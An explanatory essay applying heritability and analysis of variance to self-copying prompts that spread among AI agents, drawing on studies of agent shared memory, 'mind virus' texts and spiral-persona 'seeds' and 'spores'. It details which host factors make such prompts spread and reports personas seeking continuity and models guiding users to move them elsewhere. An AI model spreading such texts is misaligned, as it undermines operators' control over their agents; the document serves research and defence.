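# Heritability of fitness in self-copying prompts whose effect depends on the host model

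## Prompts that get copied, and what it means to inherit fitness

A self-copying prompt is a text that, when a language model reads it, tends to make the model pass the same text to other models. Some of these prompts spread more widely than others, and the same prompt can spread through one group of AI systems but stall in another. The performance of crops and livestock also varies with their surroundings, and much of the vocabulary geneticists use to study them applies here. The central term is heritability, which is roughly the share of the variation in a population that comes from differences parents can pass on.

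Suppose several AI systems work on one software project and share a folder of notes. One note recommends writing dates with the year first and ends with a request that each reader repeat the note at the top of the next file it writes. A system that drafts documentation adopts the date format and puts the note at the top of its new file, where the next reader will see it. Another system, which runs tests, also adopts the date format, but it writes only a table of results and leaves the note out. The same text therefore produced one copy in the first system and none in the second.

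### What reads the note

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The operator usually places a standing text, the *system prompt*, in front of everything else the model reads. It sets the model's role and rules, such as following a folder's conventions or reporting only test results. A *tool* is an operation that the model can trigger by writing a command, such as opening a file or sending a message. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, points out that agents with access to files, code and browsers perform actions rather than just describe them. The *host* of a self-copying prompt is the model with its system prompt,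 tools and memory. Hosts with the same model, system prompt and tools form a *host type*.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes text-based systems in which one agent's output is appended directly to the next agent's input. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which agents can leave text in a shared memory space and check it later for updates. The folder of notes imitates this shared memory.

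Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, built a small, harmless version of such a store and logged every step. Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks. The system prompt offered four operations, one per step: list the names of the stored entries, read an entry, write an entry, or submit an answer. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. In one run, one of these agents saved 34 as its half and the other saved 39. Without sending any messages, each then listed the store again, read the other's number, used it as input and submitted the product, 1326.

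The entries in that experiment were plain numbers and did not ask anyone to repeat them, so the experiment did not measure self-copying. It does show that an ordinary feature of the host can strongly affect whether a stored text is read. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed a system prompt clause asking agents to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which agents running the model gpt-6-astra read one another's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The same drop appeared in a second, independently built version of the experiment. Models also differed in how often they wrote an intermediate result, from none of their runs to all of them. A note in a shared folder can only spread through agents that open the folder and write something afterwards, so differences like these would affect its spread regardless of its wording. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026)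 likewise found in *Mind Viruses* that the spread of self-propagating texts depends on the host model and on the agent's existing instructions.

### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

An organism's *genotype* is its hereditary information, and its *phenotype* is its observable traits, from leaf shape to behaviour. For a self-copying prompt, the text is like the genotype and the model's behaviour after reading it is like the phenotype. The two agents in the shared folder had the same genotype but showed different phenotypes. The analogy is loose in that a plant's genes help to build the plant, while a prompt enters a host that somebody else has already built.

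*Fitness* here means the number of further hosts in which a prompt, present in one host, installs a copy of itself. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may repeat a note in one run and drop it in the next. The useful measure is therefore an average over many runs, which is always specific to a host type or a mix of types.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* defines a trait as heritable when it varies in a population and offspring resemble their parents in it more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) distinguishes two common measures of heritability. The first is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. The second is the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's value from the parent's. The *heritability of fitness*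 of self-copying prompts is a measure of the first kind. It is the fraction of the variation in copying success that comes from differences between prompts and so can pass to their copies.

### Why exact copying is not enough

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known short statement of what evolution by natural selection requires. Individuals in a population must differ in form or behaviour, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to future generations. Lewontin summarises the third principle as "fitness is heritable". He specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. Any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, not only organisms.

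Prompts vary, and some spread more than others, so they appear to meet Lewontin's first two principles of natural selection. The third principle concerns the correlation in *fitness* between parent and offspring. Software can copy a text without error, which no organism manages with its genes, but a perfect copy can do badly even if its parent did well.

His own review contains a clear example. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues grew RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme and the chemical building blocks. Occasional mistakes produced mutants, one of which resisted a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the inhibitor in the tube, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. If both kinds multiplied with the inhibitor present and their offspring were then moved to a tube without it, the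 mutant's descendants would still carry the mutant sequence but would no longer reproduce any faster than the rest.

With prompts the advantage can also change hands. Take two prompts, P and Q, and two host types, A and B, with these invented numbers of copies:

| | In host type A | In host type B | Average over equal numbers of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |

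Even when every copy of the prompt is exact, the correlation between a parent's success and its copies' success depends on which hosts the copies land in. If each copy is equally likely to land in host type A or B, the copies leave two copies each on average, whether their parent left three or one, and the correlation is zero. If each copy always lands in its parent's host type, the copies of a three-copy parent leave three each, the copies of a one-copy parent leave one each, and the correlation is perfect.

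Godfrey-Smith objects to Lewontin's third principle on the grounds that a trait can evolve even if fitness is not heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Similarly, if P and Q start in equal numbers, all in hosts of type A, P's share rises from half to three quarters in the next generation. If those copies then scatter evenly over A and B, P's share stays at three quarters. A prompt's rise over a single generation is therefore weak evidence that it will keep rising.

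A later formulation by Lewontin, from 1980, avoids the objection by requiring that a *trait* be heritable and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. If the trait is the text itself, exact copying satisfies the inheritance condition. But in an even mix of A and B, the two prompts leave the same number of copies on average, so the fitness condition fails. Under either formulation, perfect inheritance of the text does not determine whether one prompt will keep spreading more than another.

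High heritability does not guarantee change either. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which a trait such as wealth has a heritability of 0.74 and goes with having more offspring. The population still does not change, because offspring tend to have slightly less of the trait than their parents. The same could happen to prompts if hosts tended to drop a useful clause when copying them.

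### A number that belongs to a population

A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have a low heritability, because heritability concerns only the variation in a trait. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of the number of fingers on a human hand. Genes are deeply involved in building five fingers, but much of the variation in the number comes from accidents with power tools and machines. Prompts can be a more extreme case. Every copy of P depends on P's wording, since without the text there is nothing to copy, yet the heritability of fitness in the even mix of A and B is zero.

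Heritability also describes variation across a population, not the makeup of an individual. Height has a heritability of about 80 per cent. *From observational to dynamic genetics* explains that this means genetic differences account for 80 per cent of the variation in height between people in the population, not that 80 per cent of one person's height comes from genes and the rest from things like diet. In the same way, a heritability of 0.4 for the copying success of a set of prompts would not mean that the wording caused four of every ten copies.

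The figure also changes with the population, even when every individual prompt and host stays the same. Lewontin wrote in 1974, in a passage that *Diversity and its causes* quotes, that dividing up variation depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". The invented numbers for P and Q show how strongly. Keep the two prompts equally common and let copies land at random:

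- If all hosts are of type A, every difference in copying success is a difference between prompts, and the heritability of fitness is 100 per cent.
- If four fifths of the hosts are of type A, P averages 2.6 copies and Q averages 1.4. The heritability is 36 per cent.
- If four fifths are of type B, the heritability is again 36 per cent, but now Q has the advantage.
- If the mix is even, it is zero.

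Heritability also depends on which prompts are included. If the even mix gains a third prompt, as common as each of the others, that leaves no copies in either host type, heritability rises from zero to about 57 per cent, although P, Q and the hosts behave as before. A published figure for "the heritability of prompt success" would therefore mean little without a list of the prompts and hosts used to calculate it.

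*Genes, culture, and scientific racism* distinguishes two senses of heritability. The narrow sense dates from the 1930s and helps breeders predict how a herd or crop will respond to selection. The broad sense, which behaviour geneticists introduced later, counts more kinds of genetic variation, including variation that arises because particular genotypes do well in particular environments. In the broad sense, the even mix of A and B would have a heritability of 100 per cent, since all of its variation comes from which prompt meets which host. But someone trying to breed a better-spreading prompt in that mix would gain nothing by picking P over Q. The heritability of fitness therefore counts only differences between the prompts' average fitness over all hosts.

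### Two questions

A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests how one might look for the source of a prompt's success. Take two students, one 6 feet 2 inches tall and the other 4 feet 2, clone both, and raise each clone in the other student's environment. If each clone grows to the height of its original, the difference came from genes. If each grows to the height of the other student, it came from the environment, and if both reach 5 feet 8, it came from both. Nobody can do this with people, but it is easy with prompts, because the text is easy to copy and an operator can start a fresh host of the same type as often as needed.

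Prompt P leaves three copies in host type A, and prompt Q leaves three in host type B. If they swap hosts, each leaves only one. The two prompts do equally well on average, and so do the two host types, so the drop comes from how prompts and hosts are paired.

This raises two questions. The first is how much of a prompt's success passes to its copies, given the hosts in which they are likely to land. The second is which entity the success belongs to. Philosophers of biology distinguish the *replicator*, which makes copies of itself, from the *interactor*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some replicators leave more copies than others. The prompt is the obvious replicator. The interactor could be the prompt alone or the prompt together with the host running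 it. The choice matters for P and Q because P is no fitter than Q in the even mix, but three times as fit as Q in a host of type A.

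## How a prompt and its host together produce copies

Prompt P leaves three copies in host type A and only one in host type B. Splitting one round of copying into five steps helps show where such a difference arises. First, the prompt enters the host's *context*, which is all the text the model processes when it generates its next words. Then the model acts on the prompt, the model writes out a copy, a tool delivers the copy, and a new host takes it in.

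### Where each step can fail

A prompt can sit in a file for weeks without entering any context. Whether it enters one depends most on the agent's tools and system prompt. An agent cannot read a note in a shared folder without a command for opening files, and it may not use that command unless the system prompt includes an instruction to do so, as in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues.

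Whether a model acts on what it has read depends mainly on which model it is. When Papadopoulos and colleagues put self-copying texts directly into Claude Sonnet 4.6's standing instructions, the model deleted the texts and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its susceptibility. The system prompt can still override a model's tendencies, since a short warning there about self-spreading texts made susceptible agents almost completely immune.

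Whether an agent writes out a copy depends on its model and on the task its system prompt sets. The test-running agent in the shared folder adopted the date format but had no place for the note in its table of results. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw something similar in coding agents, which often took up a text in one session but did not pass it on in the next, when they were working on their project files. In some systems the software makes the copy, because the shared memory stores every incoming text word for word, whether or not the text influenced the model.

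Delivery depends on an agent's tools and on which agents those tools reach. In a simulated coding team of six agents, the agent that started with the text could message either all five others or only one. When it had only one contact, few agents adopted the idea, because the text rarely spread beyond that contact.

The last step depends on a second host, which has its own model, system prompt and tools. For example, agents were more suspicious of a message when their instructions described the exchange as taking place on a social network. Where the new host stores the text also affects the next round. The agents in these experiments lost their conversation after each session and kept only their files. The model read one of those files every time, because the software inserted it into the system prompt, but read the others only if it opened them.

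Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded which side was responsible when an attempt failed:

| Where the sender kept the text | Success | Sender did not pass it on | Recipient did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file that feeds the system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

These figures can be roughly separated into sending and uptake. Senders with the text in their system prompt passed it on in 77 per cent of attempts, and recipients took it up in about 71 per cent of those. For senders with the text in another file, the figures were about 31 and 55 per cent. Most of the gap therefore arises before the text leaves the sender. However, the agents chose where to keep the text, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the agents that chose each location.

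Other instructions in the system prompt may also affect how often an agent passes a text on. The agents that started each chain had the text as their only standing instruction, and they failed to pass it on in 1 per cent of attempts. Later agents, which usually had the text alongside their ordinary instructions, failed in 23 per cent.

### Multiplying the steps

Copying success is the number of recipients within reach multiplied by the probability of each step:

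W = n × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here W is the expected number of copies, and n is the number of recipients the host's tools can reach. The five probabilities follow the order of the steps, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For example, p₃ is the probability that the model writes out a copy, given that it has read the prompt and acted on it.

The totals for P and Q could arise if type A hosts write documentation and P is about date formats, while type B hosts review code and Q is about comment layout. Type C hosts would read the same folder but have no tool for sending or sharing anything. All the numbers are invented.

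| | P in A | Q in A | P in B | Q in B | Either in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients within reach (n) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Prompt enters the context (p₁) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| Model acts on it (p₂) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | any |
| Model writes out a copy (p₃) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | any |
| Tool delivers it (p₄) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| New host takes it in (p₅) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
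| **Expected copies (W)** | **3** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **0** |

P and Q differ only in how likely each model is to act on them. The hosts also differ in other ways. Type B reaches twice as many recipients as type A but opens the folder half as often. Neither prompt leaves any copies in type C, and no rewording would change that.

Because the factors multiply, changing the host also changes the gap between prompts. If hosts of type A could reach 20 recipients instead of 10, P would leave six copies there and Q two. The gap would double from two copies to four, although both texts stayed the same and P still left three times as many copies as Q.

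The multiplication also has to be done within each host type, before averaging across types. If half the hosts always open the folder but never write anything, and the other half always write but never open the folder, no host copies the note. Multiplying the average chances of reading and writing, each one half, would wrongly predict that a quarter of hosts copy it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues use a shorter version of the same calculation, which combines all five steps into p, the chance that one encounter passes the text to a new agent. The text tends to spread exponentially once each carrier meets more than 1/p others. At a success rate of 55 per cent, two encounters per carrier would be enough. The rule assumes that p stays steady across carriers and that most agents a carrier meets do not yet have the text.

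### What counts as the genotype

The formula counts copies, but models often reword what they pass on, which makes it less clear what counts as a copy. In one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents met in pairs along a chain and restated the message in their own words. An appeal for AI rights gradually lost its position on rights, until little remained except a commitment to treat the next agent as real and ask it to do the same. Messages that changed this way could keep spreading just as well as before.

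Suppose a host sends four messages and the recipients keep all of them. One repeats the prompt word for word, two restate it in different words, and one contains only its request to be passed on. The prompt has left one copy if its genotype is the exact text, three if it is the meaning, and four if it is whatever pattern makes recipients pass a message on.

Exact text is the easiest genotype to measure, since anyone can compare two files. Differences in wording are then heritable, and a paraphrase starts a new lineage with its own fitness, so a prompt whose paraphrases spread widely looks like a failure. If meaning is the genotype, differences in message are heritable and the wording can vary freely, but somebody has to decide when two messages mean the same thing. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model score agents' answers from 0 to 2 for how fully they expressed the original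 ideology. Stricter scoring would lower the measured inheritance in the same chain.

A dispute over *spiral personas* concerns the broadest option, a pattern that can survive changes of both wording and message. A persona is a character that a model plays. From about April 2025, many ChatGPT users reported that a persona had "awakened" in their chats, often one preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez examined hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly more, and found users posting "seeds" and "spores". Seeds are short prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chats, while spores store the details of a particular persona so that it can return. These texts usually needed a person to carry them from one model to the next, unlike a self-copying prompt in a network of agents.

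Lopez regards the persona as the agent and the model more as its substrate. The great majority of cases began with GPT-4o, but most large models could keep a persona going afterwards, and the AI often guided the user in setting it up with another provider. On this view, the heritable trait is the persona's character, so a spore that restores the same character on a different model has made a copy, even if the new model phrases everything differently. Lopez also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona of the right general kind. This is some evidence that the texts work on more than one model, though it rests on a few trials and one person's impression of the results.

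Raymond Douglas disagrees in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that the replicator is the pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom. On his account, the AI is no more the replicator than a person who falls under a persona's influence and posts its seeds. A persona can therefore sincerely want peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spreads aggressively. On this view, the heritable features are those that help the pattern spread. Douglas expects features such as continuity-seeking and seed-spreading to survive moves between models, and decorative ones such as spirals and alchemical symbols to drift, though he allows that the spirals may have a function.

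Some comments on *Persona Parasitology* question whether natural selection is involved at all. One commenter argues that the behaviour came from training pressure on the model's *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text), and that new cases largely stopped appearing when GPT-4o was withdrawn. If so, two personas might resemble each other because the same model produced both, much as two unrelated plants may be stunted by the same poor soil. Counting that resemblance as inheritance would make heritability look too high.

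*Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) gives a compatible account of how the wave ended. OpenAI trained its models not to support the personas, redirected suspicious conversations to another model, and finally removed GPT-4o from the chat interface. The prompts are still available, but they stopped spreading without their hosts, which is hard to explain if their fitness lay in the wording alone. This does not show whether some seeds outcompeted others while GPT-4o was still running.

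A persona may usually be a combination of prompt and weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during initial training on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. A seed might then work by bringing out a character that the weights already contain, which would explain how a short text can produce such an elaborate persona. Copying the seed passes on only part of what made the persona, and the new host has to supply the rest. *Persona self-replication experiment* notes that pasting a conversation into a different model does not reliably produce the same persona, although some personas move more easily than others.

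The heritable unit could also be smaller than a persona. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems conceive of their own identity, suggests that a persuasive rhetorical move or a way of expressing uncertainty could spread between systems whose personas otherwise differ. Exact text remains the most practical unit for measuring copying success, provided that researchers count paraphrases separately.

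### The host's behaviour as an extended phenotype

If the genotype is a text, its phenotype is the behaviour of a separate system. The matching concept in biology is the *extended phenotype*, which Richard Dawkins introduced in 1982 to describe the effects a gene has beyond the body that carries it, such as a beaver's dam. *Extended phenotype in evolutionary medicine* (Valentino and Greenspan, 2019) concentrates on cases in which a gene in one organism affects the traits of another.

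Some viruses make caterpillars climb to the top of a plant before they die. The bodies then liquefy and spread the virus over the leaves below. Biologists have traced part of this behaviour to a viral gene called *egt*. In a virus of the gypsy moth, deleting the gene disrupts the climbing and reinserting the gene restores it, according to *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae*. This is good evidence that a viral gene affects the caterpillar's behaviour.

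A researcher can easily run the same test on a prompt by removing the request to repeat the note, giving the shortened note to a fresh host of the same type, and then putting the request back. If copying stops when the request is removed and resumes when it is restored, the request made the difference in that host type.

A second test is whether the host's behaviour helps the text spread. *Survival of the feces*, a study of lungworms in cane toads, points out that a change in an infected animal may be the parasite's doing or the animal's own defence, as fever is. If the change helps the parasite spread, it may be manipulation. Repeating the note at the top of a new file passes this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's warning to the other agent fails it, because the warning worked against the spread of the text that provoked it. Adopting the date format falls in between, since the note causes it but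 using the format doesn't by itself make more copies.

The caterpillars also show how much an extended phenotype can depend on the host. In *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* (2015), Han, van Houte and colleagues infected beet armyworm caterpillars with a virus with most of *egt* deleted. These caterpillars did not climb, but they also died sooner, after about 65 hours on average compared with 74 for those given the normal virus. The researchers suggest that *egt* works by keeping the caterpillar alive long enough to start climbing. In an earlier experiment they describe, infected caterpillars moved towards light before dying, and died at the bottom of the jar when the light came from below. The virus seems to depend on the caterpillar's ability to respond to light, much as a prompt depends on a model's ability to follow instructions.

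The analogy is weaker in one respect. According to Cloutier (2013) in *Host manipulation by parasites*, Dawkins describes the parasitised host's phenotype as altered in a way that works against the host's own genes. A language model has no genes that lose out when it copies a note. The closest equivalent is the operator's purpose, which a note about date formats may serve well.

With that reservation, copying behaviour fits the concept, but only for a named host type. Caterpillars don't always need *egt* to climb. Han and colleagues note that when researchers deleted it from a different virus, infected beet armyworm caterpillars still died high up. Similarly, the request to repeat the note may cause copying in a host that writes documentation, but it cannot cause any in a host of type C.

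## Dividing variation in copying success between prompt, host and pairing

Removing a request from a prompt and then restoring it tests one prompt in one host. A researcher comparing dozens of prompts and host types also needs to know how much of the variation in copying success is associated with the prompts, how much with the hosts, and how much with particular combinations of the two. Geneticists measure such shares with *analysis of variance*, which splits the variation in a set of results into parts and measures each one.

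### Four sources of difference

The analysis treats the number of copies from a single run as a sum:

copies = overall mean + prompt effect + host effect + pairing effect + chance

The overall mean is the average copying success over every prompt and every host in the population. The prompt effect is the difference between a prompt's average over all hosts and the overall mean. The host effect is the difference between a host type's average over all prompts and the overall mean. Adding these three terms gives a prediction for each prompt in each host type, and the pairing effect is the difference between the pair's actual average and that prediction. Chance is the remaining variation between runs of the same prompt in the same host type. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) sets out the same equation for genotypes and environments.

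The *variance* of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. All the averages here give common prompts and common hosts more weight than rare ones. If prompts meet hosts at random, the four effects are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

V_total = V_prompt + V_host + V_pair + V_noise

An exact copy keeps its parent's prompt effect. The host and pairing effects can change with the next host, and chance starts afresh with every run. Only the prompt effect is sure to pass to the copies, so

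heritability of fitness = V_prompt / (V_prompt + V_host + V_pair + V_noise)

When prompts do not meet hosts at random, the sum needs another term for the correlation between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plants that tend to grow large because of their genes and also send their roots into richer soil. Their height then varies more than the separate effects of genes and soil would suggest. Similarly, notes about date formats could collect in the folders that documentation agents open most.

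### Why the whole prompt effect counts

Breeders of sexual species usually can't count the whole genetic effect, because each parent passes on only half its genes and the combinations break up. Suppose plants with two copies of a gene variant *a* grow 1 unit high, while plants with at least one copy of *A* grow 2 units. Two parents with one copy of each variant are both 2 units high, but on average a quarter of their offspring inherit *a* from both and reach only 1. Predictions therefore rely on *additive* effects, the part of a gene's influence that stays the same whatever other genes accompany it. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of oaks, had to use total genetic variance because it lacked controlled crosses, and it cautions that offspring do not necessarily inherit traits that depend on combinations of genes.

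Asexual organisms pass on their whole genome. Bourrat (2022), in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory*, points out that interactions between genes should therefore be the same in parent and offspring, apart from mutations, and so belong in measures of heritability. For example, *Intraspecific Phenotypic Variation and Morphological Divergence of Strains of Folsomia candida* divides the variance between strains of clonal springtails by the total variance, without separating out additive effects.

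The same is true of a prompt copied word for word. Suppose a host copies a note only if it contains both a request to repeat the note and, in the next sentence, a reason to do so. Every exact copy contains both sentences, so it inherits the whole advantage. If a host instead merged lines from two notes into a new one, it could separate the sentences, and the formula would overstate what the new note inherits.

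The pairing of a prompt with a host differs from the combination of two sentences within a prompt because a copy may end up with a different host. The numerator therefore excludes V_pair, unlike that of broad-sense heritability, which *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* describes as a poor predictor.

### Two worked tables

This example, with invented numbers, has two new prompts, J and K, and two host types, X and Y. The two prompts are equally common, and so are the two host types. Every run of the same prompt-host pair gives the same result, so V_noise is zero.

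| Additive case | In host type X | In host type Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt J | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt K | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

J's average is one copy above the overall mean of 3 and K's is one below, so V_prompt is 1. The host types' averages are also one above and one below, so V_host is 1. Adding the prompt and host differences to the mean gives all four values exactly (for J in X, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5), so V_pair is zero and heritability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

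Now suppose the prompts have opposite strengths:

| Rank reversal | In host type X | In host type Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt J | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt K | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every average is 3, so the prompt and host effects are all zero, and so is heritability. The predicted count for each pair is also 3, and each actual count differs from it by two copies, so V_pair is 4.

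As with P and Q, heritability depends on the host mix. The separate variances show why:

| Share of hosts that are X | J's average | K's average | V_prompt | V_pair | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| One half | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| All | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Only the host mix changes across the four rows. The texts, each host type's response to them, and the total variance of 4 stay the same. If q is the share of hosts that are X, heritability in this table is (2q − 1)².

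When the effects of prompt and host are additive, heritability depends less on the mix of hosts, but it still changes. If three quarters of the hosts are X, J still averages two copies more than K because the effects are additive, so V_prompt is still 1. V_host falls to 0.75 because the hosts are more alike, which raises heritability to about 0.57.

The researcher therefore has to choose a mix before calculating heritability. *Diversity and its causes* describes some of the options: equal numbers of everything, a mix that suits the researcher's interests, or one that reflects the population's actual history. To predict which prompts will spread in a particular network, the researcher should use that network's own mix.

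### Parallel, spreading and crossing lines

A *reaction norm* is the full set of outcomes that one genotype produces across a range of environments. Geneticists usually draw it as a line, with the environment along the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical. For prompts, the host types go along the horizontal axis and each prompt has its own line showing its copying success. With J and K there are three patterns to distinguish:

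| Pattern | J in X and Y | K in X and Y | J's lead in X | J's lead in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | 5 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Spreading lines | 8 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crossing lines | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 4 | −4 |

Parallel lines have no pairing variance. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* contrasts them with crossing lines, where genotypes change rank between environments. Spreading lines also produce pairing variance, because J's lead over K depends on the host, but J is the better choice in both host types. With equal numbers of each host type, pairing accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in the spreading case and 100 per cent in the crossing case.

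Real populations can show both. In crop data, *Partitioning the forms of genotype-by-environment interaction in the reaction norm analysis* finds that varieties differ more from one another where average yields are higher, and that some of their lines cross. Lewontin replotted older measurements by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky of how many fruit fly larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes survived poorly at every temperature, but most varied considerably, and many of their lines crossed. Survival is a component of fitness, so it is closer to copying success than a trait such as height.

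Host types, unlike temperatures, have no natural order, so the slope of a prompt's line depends on where the researcher places each host on the axis. One solution is to order hosts by their average copying success. Whether prompts J and K swap rank between hosts X and Y doesn't depend on the order.

### When pairing variance depends on the scale

The spreading lines raise a problem of measurement. Suppose the results are success rates, meaning the probability that one encounter installs a copy:

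| | In host type X | In host type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt J | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prompt K | 0.4 | 0.2 |

*The geometry of G × E* expresses an interaction between a gene and an environment as a difference between two differences. Here J leads K by 0.4 in X and by 0.2 in Y, so the interaction is 0.2 and the pairing variance is above zero. But J also succeeds twice as often as K in both host types. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances, so on a log scale the two lines are parallel and the pairing variance is zero.

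Someone who cares about how often hosts resist a prompt could compare ratios of failure rates, and would again find an interaction in the same data. J fails a third as often as K in X (0.2 against 0.6) but three quarters as often in Y (0.6 against 0.8).

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychology experiments that measure the probability of a response. He argued that such a probability is interesting only for what it reveals about some underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before drawing conclusions from an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, returned to the point because they suspected that experimental psychologists had forgotten it. They call an interaction *removable* if some change of scale that keeps all values in the same order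 can undo it, and they say that only interactions that cross over are not removable.

If J beats K in host type X and K beats J in host type Y, any rescaling that preserves order keeps both results. J's value minus K's is therefore positive in X and negative in Y on every such scale, so the lines can never be parallel. The 5, 1, 1, 5 table shows an interaction whether the researcher counts copies, takes logarithms or uses ranks.

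Genetic data suggest that the choice of scale often matters. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) used records of about 300,000 people in UK Biobank, a large medical database, to test whether genetic scores for height had different effects in men and women. The interaction was highly significant when height was measured in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.09). A gene variant that makes people 1 per cent taller adds more centimetres to men because men are already taller. For testosterone, most of the interactions with sex remained on every scale tried.

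Across 32 traits, 188 interactions with sex were significant on the original scale. Taking logarithms eliminated 23 per cent of them, and 46 per cent lost significance on at least one of the scales that Costantino and colleagues tested. The remaining interactions do not all involve a reversal, since the researchers tested only whether an interaction stayed significant on a limited family of scales.

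A logarithmic scale suits questions about mechanism. A host's reach multiplies every prompt's copies, so on a count scale the differences between prompts grow with the host's reach, while on a logarithmic scale reach is only a host effect. But zero has no logarithm, so the logarithmic scale can't include the zero counts from hosts of type C. The next generation also consists of actual copies, so a heritability meant to predict which prompts will become more common should use the count.

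### How much chance can add

The tables for J and K left out variation due to chance. We can estimate how large it might be for prompt P in host type A from the probabilities in the previous section. The model acts on P with a probability of 0.75 and then writes out a copy with a probability of 0.8, so it sends out a copy in 60 per cent of runs. Suppose the copy goes to all ten recipients, and each independently takes it with a probability of 0.5. A run then produces either no copies or about five. The average is 3, as before, but the variance between runs is 7.5. For prompt Q, which sends out a copy in only 20 per cent of runs, the variance is 4.5.

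In a population of type A hosts with equal numbers of P and Q, V_prompt is 1 and V_noise averages 6. The heritability of copying success in a single run is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14. The earlier figure of 100 per cent for this population applies to the prompts' average copying success.

If a researcher scores each prompt on its average over ten runs, the chance variance falls from 6 to 0.6 and heritability rises to about 0.63, closer to that higher figure. Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, found a similar effect in yeast engineered to grow in clusters. In nearly every population they simulated from their measurements, the number of cells in a cluster when it reproduced was more heritable than the shape of the individual cells, although cell shape determines how large a cluster can grow. This is because random differences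 between cells tend to cancel out over a whole cluster. A heritability estimate for prompts should therefore be reported with the number of runs averaged in each score.

### An experiment that estimates all four terms

Watching prompts spread in an existing network would not be enough to separate the terms. Suppose that, in the additive case, J appeared only in X hosts and K only in Y hosts. J would leave five copies and K one, and an observer could attribute the whole difference to either the prompts or the hosts.

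A *crossed design* avoids this by putting every prompt into every host type. Suppose a researcher takes 40 harmless prompts and 20 host types in a closed test network, and runs each of the 800 pairs ten times. Each run has to start with a fresh host, since a note left in memory from one run could affect the next. The potential recipients also have to be the same throughout, because the last step of copying depends on them. If the prompts and host types are random samples from larger collections, the 8,000 results give four estimates, subject to the usual small-sample corrections:

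- The ten runs of the same pair differ from one another only by chance, so their variance, averaged over all pairs, estimates V_noise.
- Subtracting the prompt and host effects from each pair's average leaves values with a variance of V_pair + V_noise/10.
- The averages of the 40 prompts have a variance of V_prompt + V_pair/20 + V_noise/200.
- The averages of the 20 host types have a variance of V_host + V_pair/40 + V_noise/400.

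The researcher can work down the list, using each estimate to solve for the next.

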